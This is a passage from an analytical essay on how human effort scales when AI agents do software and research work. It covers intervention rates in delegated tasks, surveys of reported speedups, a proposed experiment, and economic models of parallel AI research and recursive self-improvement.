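Sixty hours of work would need about seven interventions whether researchers handed it over as 60 one-hour tasks or as ten six-hour tasks. With the longer tasks, the share that had at least one intervention would rise from 11 to 50 per cent, but the number of interventions would stay proportional to the amount of work.

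Later figures allow a rough test of the constant rate. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of 2-to-4-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For 4-to-8-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes the 46 per cent as a share of the tasks that researchers delegated. The remaining tasks therefore include failures as well as those that needed intervention, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier result for successful tasks.

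If tasks in the two groups averaged three and six hours, and the need for help arose at a constant rate, the longer tasks' share would be the square of the shorter tasks' share. That would be 5 per cent in March and 21 per cent in October, well below the reported 13 and 35 per cent. Taken literally, the gap suggests that the need for help grows roughly with the square root of task length.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern, as Zhao showed for agents' error rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing software for running models. Researchers may also delegate a long task only when they expect it to go well. Because the two groups contain different tasks, comparing them can't separate these explanations from a real fall in interventions per hour.

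Even an exact count of interventions would not measure human effort, because interventions can differ in length. At an average of 0.69 interventions per six-hour task, one-minute replies would take 41 seconds of attention per task, while 45-minute corrections would take 31 minutes. Writing the instructions and reading the result would add time in either case. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

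### Speed and value

Workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them differ depending on whether they are asked about speed or value. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three different ways how much more value they produced with AI, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

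Answers about speed and value can differ and both be right, because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose someone works 40 hours and completes tasks that would have taken 120 hours without AI, so their speed has tripled. If half of those 120 hours represent tasks as valuable as their usual work, and the other half represent convenient dashboards worth a fifth as much per hour, their output is worth 60 + 12 = 72 hours of their usual work, or 1.8 times as much as before.

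The answer about speed is closer to a measure of human effort on a fixed task, but it covers only tasks that people chose because AI made them easier. The answer about value is useful to a manager deciding whether AI tools are worth their cost. Neither answer shows whether the saving changes with the size of a project.

METR also has reasons to doubt the size of both answers. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded, and its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. The staff may have been more cautious because they knew that developers in METR's first trial had overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold value or more. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

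### A direct test

None of these sources measures human hours across tasks of different sizes.

| Source | What it measures | Nearest evidence on human effort |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Pull requests, reviews and time to merge | Days and times of recorded activity |
| Demirer and colleagues | Output from lines of code to releases | None; the model holds human effort fixed |
| OpenAI | Agents' running time and success at tasks | Number of interventions |
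| METR's survey | Reported speed and value | People's own estimates of time saved |

A direct test would give people projects of different sizes and record all the attention each one took. The projects could be programs of 10, 30, 100 and 300 similar modules, with the same share of decisions that only a person could make. Researchers would assign the projects at random and use the same version of the agents throughout, so that improvements in the agents could not hide linear growth in attention. Everyone would use agents, so unlike METR's trials, the test could include developers who refuse to work without AI.

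Participants would have to record short replies and evening reading as well as long sessions at a desk. Software could log when they were active, and they could answer occasional prompts about what they were doing, so that researchers could separate specification, checking, correction and planning. Researchers would also record elapsed time and agent work. To keep people from saving time by checking less, every program would have to pass the same hidden tests. Researchers would follow the programs for several months and add the time spent on later repairs to each project's total.

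They could then fit the formula

H = a + bE^α

where a is the fixed cost, b sets the scale of the remaining effort, and α is 1 for linear growth and 0.5 for square-root growth. Leaving out the fixed cost could give the wrong answer. In the program from earlier sections, people spend 1 hour on the plan and 6 minutes on each module, so the four sizes take 2, 4, 11 and 31 hours. This is exactly linear growth, but a fit without a fixed cost would give α = 0.81.

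Such a study could be fairly small. If the hours for projects of the same size typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.6, and there is no fixed overhead, ten projects of each size would be enough to estimate α to within about ±0.12 with 95 per cent confidence. At the rates in the example, all 40 projects would take about 480 hours of attention. Estimating the fixed overhead too would require more or larger projects.

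Two additions would help explain the result. Giving half the participants complete tests in advance would show whether tests only reduce the hours per module or also change how the total grows. Giving the same 100-module program to teams of one, two and four people would measure organisational scaling, including the hours spent coordinating.

A company could run a cheaper version of this experiment when it has to move many of its programs to a new system. The programs would differ in size, but the work on each would be similar. If the company assigned engineers to programs at random and recorded the hours of attention each program took, it could compare those hours directly. Without random assignment, it might give its largest programs to its best engineers and mistake their skill for sublinear growth in attention with program size.

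## Research: many copies and long chains of discovery

In the programming examples, people supplied the decisions that agents could not infer. Some research needs very few such decisions because its goal can be stated in one line and a computer can score the result, as when agents try to make a language model train faster. Human effort H may then approach zero, so agent work W makes up almost all of the total effort. Wall-clock time T still can't fall below the longest chain S, which in research is a series of ideas and experiments that each build on the one before.

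Even a small human share can hold research back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers what L researchers could achieve with unlimited computing power if AI could do a share α of their tasks. The upper limit on research capacity is

L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, in this case between research tasks. If people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, the limit is 22 times what they could do without AI when σ is 0.25, and 100 times when σ is 0.5. The limit disappears only when AI can do every task. How fast research can go then depends on how much extra agents help.

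### Searching for one discovery

Suppose each attempt at a discovery takes one round and has a 1 per cent chance of success. One researcher needs 100 attempts on average. If 100 copies of the researcher make independent attempts at once, the chance of at least one success in a round is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The copies need an average of about 1.6 rounds and 158 attempts, so elapsed time falls 63-fold and effort rises by 58 per cent.

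| Copies | Average rounds | Average attempts | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 105 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 158 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 100 |

Running copies in parallel can speed up the search by a factor of at most 1/q, where q is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Copies therefore save the most time when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If half of all attempts succeed, one researcher needs two rounds on average and a million copies still need one, so the speedup is at most twofold.

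Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, showed that each further cut in a project's time costs more than the last. Suppose a project will try at most 60 approaches, each with a 5 per cent chance of success. By his formulas, trying them one at a time takes an average of 19 periods and 19 attempts. Trying ten at a time takes an average of 2.4 periods and 24 attempts. Trying all 60 at once takes one period and 60 attempts. Scherer concluded that the more a project's success would be worth in each period, the more approaches it should run at once.

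Working in sequence makes it easier to learn, because attempts made at the same time can't benefit from one another's failures. If exactly one of 100 materials will work in a lamp, a researcher who never repeats a failure needs 50.5 attempts on average. A hundred copies that divide up the list need one round, so they are about 50 times as fast. If each copy picks a material at random, at least one of them finds the right one in the first round only 63 per cent of the time.

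### A chain of discoveries

Running many copies can speed up a chain of discoveries even when each depends on understanding the one before. Liang claims that adding more agents doesn't help, because "insight generation is fundamentally serial." But suppose a project needs five discoveries in order, each researcher makes one attempt per round, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. One researcher needs 500 rounds on average. A hundred copies that try independently and share each success need 7.9, and no number of copies can finish in fewer than five.

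Liang is therefore right that the chain sets a minimum, but the copies still finish 63 times as fast because the lone researcher spends nearly all of the 500 rounds on failures. His claim fits discoveries that take one long line of reasoning in which most steps succeed, but not those that take many separate guesses, such as Thomas Edison's search for a lamp filament, in which he is said to have tested 1,600 materials.

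Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. Liang explains this figure by supposing that a tenth of scientific work is serial insight, which by Amdahl's law limits the speedup to ten. A century of progress would then take at least ten years, and finishing in five would require a serial share of no more than 5 per cent. If the insight instead came from searches in which each attempt had a one-in-100 chance of success, 100 independent copies that also divided the routine work evenly would speed science up about 95-fold, provided laboratories could keep pace. Liang has no measurement of how much insight is serial and how much comes from search, so his example can't show whether copies help.

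He also cites an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if parallel effort helped, AI companies would already be sending thousands of researchers to their hardest problems. OpenAI has since done something similar with agents. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), the group behind OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, had about ten thousand agents running at once. OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent, so the result doesn't show how much using many agents helped. Human researchers also chose which version of the problem each group received, moved agents between problems and passed insights between groups.

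### Copies that have the same ideas

The 63-fold speedup depends on independent attempts, and copies with the same weights tend to produce the same ideas. If 100 copies produce only ten different attempts in each round, they need 10.5 rounds instead of 1.6. The speedup falls to 9.6, and the copies make about 1,050 attempts, more than ten times as many as a lone researcher. If the model never produces the right idea, extra copies don't help. A single agent would miss that idea too, but it can at least see what it has already tried.

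DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode gained much less from extra attempts than the simple formula would suggest. According to a METR review of agent metrics, it solved over 15 per cent of problems with 1,000 attempts per problem and over 30 per cent with a million. If the attempts had been independent and the problems equally hard, the success rate with a million attempts would have been practically 100 per cent. Some problems were harder than others, which would explain part of the gap even if the attempts had been independent.

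A person or program also has to recognise which attempts succeeded. The same review cites Brown and colleagues (2024), who found that AI models kept solving more problems as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude. But without an automatic check, the usual methods of picking an answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

In *Expenditure Horizon*, published in July 2026, METR reports a case where such a check exists. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. METR started agents from a record of about 86 seconds and compared their improvements with what the same money would buy in human work, estimated very roughly at $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement. After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents had matched human progress only up to a budget of between zero and $3,000. The apparent gains of the two older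 models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise.

Running an agent twice yields less than double the gain. METR attributes this to agents finding only some kinds of improvement, which leaves less for a second run to find. If agents could find every kind, a second run should roughly double the gain. METR warns that its set-up probably wasted money on experiments, but says that cheaper runs would not greatly change the result.

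Human research groups can also pursue approaches that are too alike. Scherer observed that approaches inside one organisation tend to follow ideas its leaders favour. He gave the example of the US Air Force's early emphasis on one way of protecting missiles from the heat of re-entry.

### Thinking faster

A researcher who thinks 100 times faster avoids these problems. Liang notes that such a system could do a year of serial reasoning in a few days. It can also do anything 100 copies can by taking on their tasks one at a time, and it can learn from each attempt before starting the next. The copies, however, can't work together to speed up a single line of reasoning.

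But experiments may take as long as before. Suppose each attempt takes a day of thinking and a day of experimenting, and one in 100 succeeds.

| Researchers | Experiments at once | Average days |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 200 |
| One who thinks 100 times faster | 1 | 101 |
| 100 copies | 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 copies | 100 | 3.2 |
| One who thinks 100 times faster | 100 | 2.0 |

Faster thinking saves only half the time if the equipment can run just one experiment at a time. If it can run 100 at once, the fast thinker finishes before the copies because it can start each experiment as soon as the idea is ready. Five discoveries that each depend on the one before require at least five days of experiments, regardless of how many researchers there are or how fast they think.

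The equipment for AI research is mostly computer chips, and agents may need to run on the same chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10 per cent. A company that uses more chips for running copies of an agent may have fewer left to test what the copies propose.

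Thinking can also be the slower part of research. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that ran its experiments on one, two or four graphics processors. Adding processors sped up the work less than proportionally, because each experiment took only a few minutes and the agents' reasoning took as long as before. The paper recommends using only as many agents as are needed to keep the available processors busy.

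### The exponent λ

Economists usually summarise the effect of extra researchers in one number. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, and which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI,

rate of progress = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of training algorithms. The exponent λ describes how much the pace rises when more people work at the same time. The parameter β describes how much harder each proportional improvement becomes as technology advances.

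With λ at 0.5, a hundred copies make progress ten times as fast as one, so they reach the same result in a tenth of the time but do ten times the total work. With λ at 0.75, they make progress 32 times as fast and do about three times the total work. A single researcher who thinks 100 times faster makes progress 100 times as fast whatever λ is, if there are no experiments to wait for.

The initial pace doesn't last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the economy as a whole. At those values, a hundred times as many researchers would make technology grow 32 times as fast at first, but only six times as fast by the time it had doubled. According to the paper, λ is hard to estimate because progress may be slow either because researchers are duplicating one another's work or because the remaining ideas are harder to find.

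Even a good estimate of λ may not apply to much larger groups. In the search with a one-in-100 chance, the effective λ is 0.98 when going from 1 copy to 10, 0.82 from 10 to 100, and 0.20 from 100 to 1,000. An estimate based only on the smaller groups would greatly overstate the speedup from the largest.

λ could be above 1 if people working at the same time give one another ideas. Scherer allowed that this might happen, though he thought learning from earlier attempts was probably more effective. *Avalon-M1* cites research finding that a city's patents rise with its population to the power of about 1.15, so a city 100 times as large has about 200 times the patents. This is weak evidence about the effect of putting more copies on one project, because inventive people may move to large cities and a count of patents doesn't show how fast anyone solved a particular problem.

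### Trammell's parallelisation technology

If λ is constant and above zero, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, calls this implausible. Trammell's example is a robot factory whose productivity no number of engineers could double in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the factory make use of more engineers, because they could test many changes at once.

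Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean anything that helps people or agents divide, coordinate and recombine research. In his model, effective research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology. If a laboratory has 1,000 agents but can find useful work for only 50 at once, adding another 9,000 would not increase its research, while a method that let 100 work usefully at once would double it.

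He gives two reasons why AI research has such a ceiling. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs but don't shorten each run. Agents also have to avoid repeating one another's plans, learn from one another's results and combine them. They can't escape these limits by trying every possible model at once, because even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings.

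The ceiling matters most for forecasts in which AI improves itself. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such feedback loops. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, in which growth accelerates without limit. Trammell objects that existing growth models let any number of researchers work at once. He distinguishes three cases.

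| How fast parallelisation technology improves | What happens once AI does the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research inputs | The conventional models' result holds |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research inputs | Growth still explodes, but later |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

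We can't tell from past growth rates which case applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held research back more than the difficulty of using them together, so the ceiling has rarely had a visible effect. The ceiling could matter much more if the number of AI researchers grew very quickly.

Cunningham, Trammell and colleagues doubt that AI research has reached even the conventional threshold. They roughly calculate that each one-point gain on Epoch's index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for progress to accelerate on its own. They estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising. Even if it passed 15 per cent, the ceiling on parallel work could still slow or prevent an explosion.

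### Why agents may coordinate better than people

Trammell also gives the main argument for expecting a high ceiling. New agents can start with the same weights and context, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Unlike the new programmers in Brooks's law, they don't take up their colleagues' time. Trammell therefore expects that replacing people with agents could cause a large but limited one-time jump in how many researchers can work together.

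Agents that are similar are easy to coordinate, but their similarity also limits what they can discover. Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers the similarity of today's copies a severe limitation, but expects developers will eventually be able to make agents more varied than people by training them in different ways.

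Experiments suggest that agents need different jobs as well as shared information. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) tested teams of agents on speeding up programs for graphics processors. In seven comparisons, agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced programs with delays 1.9 to 27.5 per cent shorter than those of agents working independently, and 1.3 to 33.9 per cent shorter than those of agents that shared experience without roles. These ranges imply that in at least one comparison, sharing without roles led to delays at least about 10 per cent longer than working independently.

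*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Without assignments from an adviser agent, parallel workers repeatedly built the same feature. Giving workers separate contexts also helped, and the benefit seems to grow over time. When the separation was removed, the loss of progress was 20 to 45 times as large over a full run as over continuations a tenth as long.

### Experiments with growing numbers of agents

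Adding agents shortens some research. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent had its own robot and tested a different way of training it. The agents copied successful methods from one another without human help, and larger groups found a reliable method much sooner. But every extra agent came with an extra robot, so the experiment doesn't show what more agents could do with the same equipment.

*AIRA_2* (2026) reports results for one, two, four and eight sub-agents working on machine-learning problems for up to 72 hours. A single formula closely fitted their scores, which rose less with each added agent. The formula assumes that enough agents could reach a perfect score in any amount of time, however short. Trammell disputes this assumption, and tests with at most eight agents can't show whether it is true.

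Larger teams also show diminishing returns. According to *Avalon-M1*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of teams of one to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks, in which scores rose more slowly as teams grew. These results don't give a value for λ, because scores can flatten near the top of a scale while research is still speeding up. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) finds that, under a fixed budget, results stop improving as runs get longer or groups get larger. Teams that communicated and could forget earlier work did 10 per cent better, on average, than strong groups of parallel agents. The number of agents a project can use therefore depends partly on how they work together, as Trammell argues.

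*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) compared ways of organising agents under fixed time limits. Sub-agents working in parallel did best when time was short and the search was broad and shallow, the kind of work in which attempts depend least on one another.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could see how many agents can work on the problem before they begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. In the underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, he also suggests studying the contest's past improvements. If most of them work without the others, people could have found them at the same time, but if they depend strongly on one another, people probably had to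 find them in sequence.

Such an experiment has to separate the efficiency lost by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. A group of 100 agents gets further in a day than one agent, so it reaches harder improvements. Researchers could control for this by timing how long each group takes to reach the same result. If one agent needs ten days to match what 100 agents achieve in one day, λ is 0.5 over that range. Each agent would need the same access to chips for experiments, because otherwise a shortage of chips would look like a failure to coordinate.
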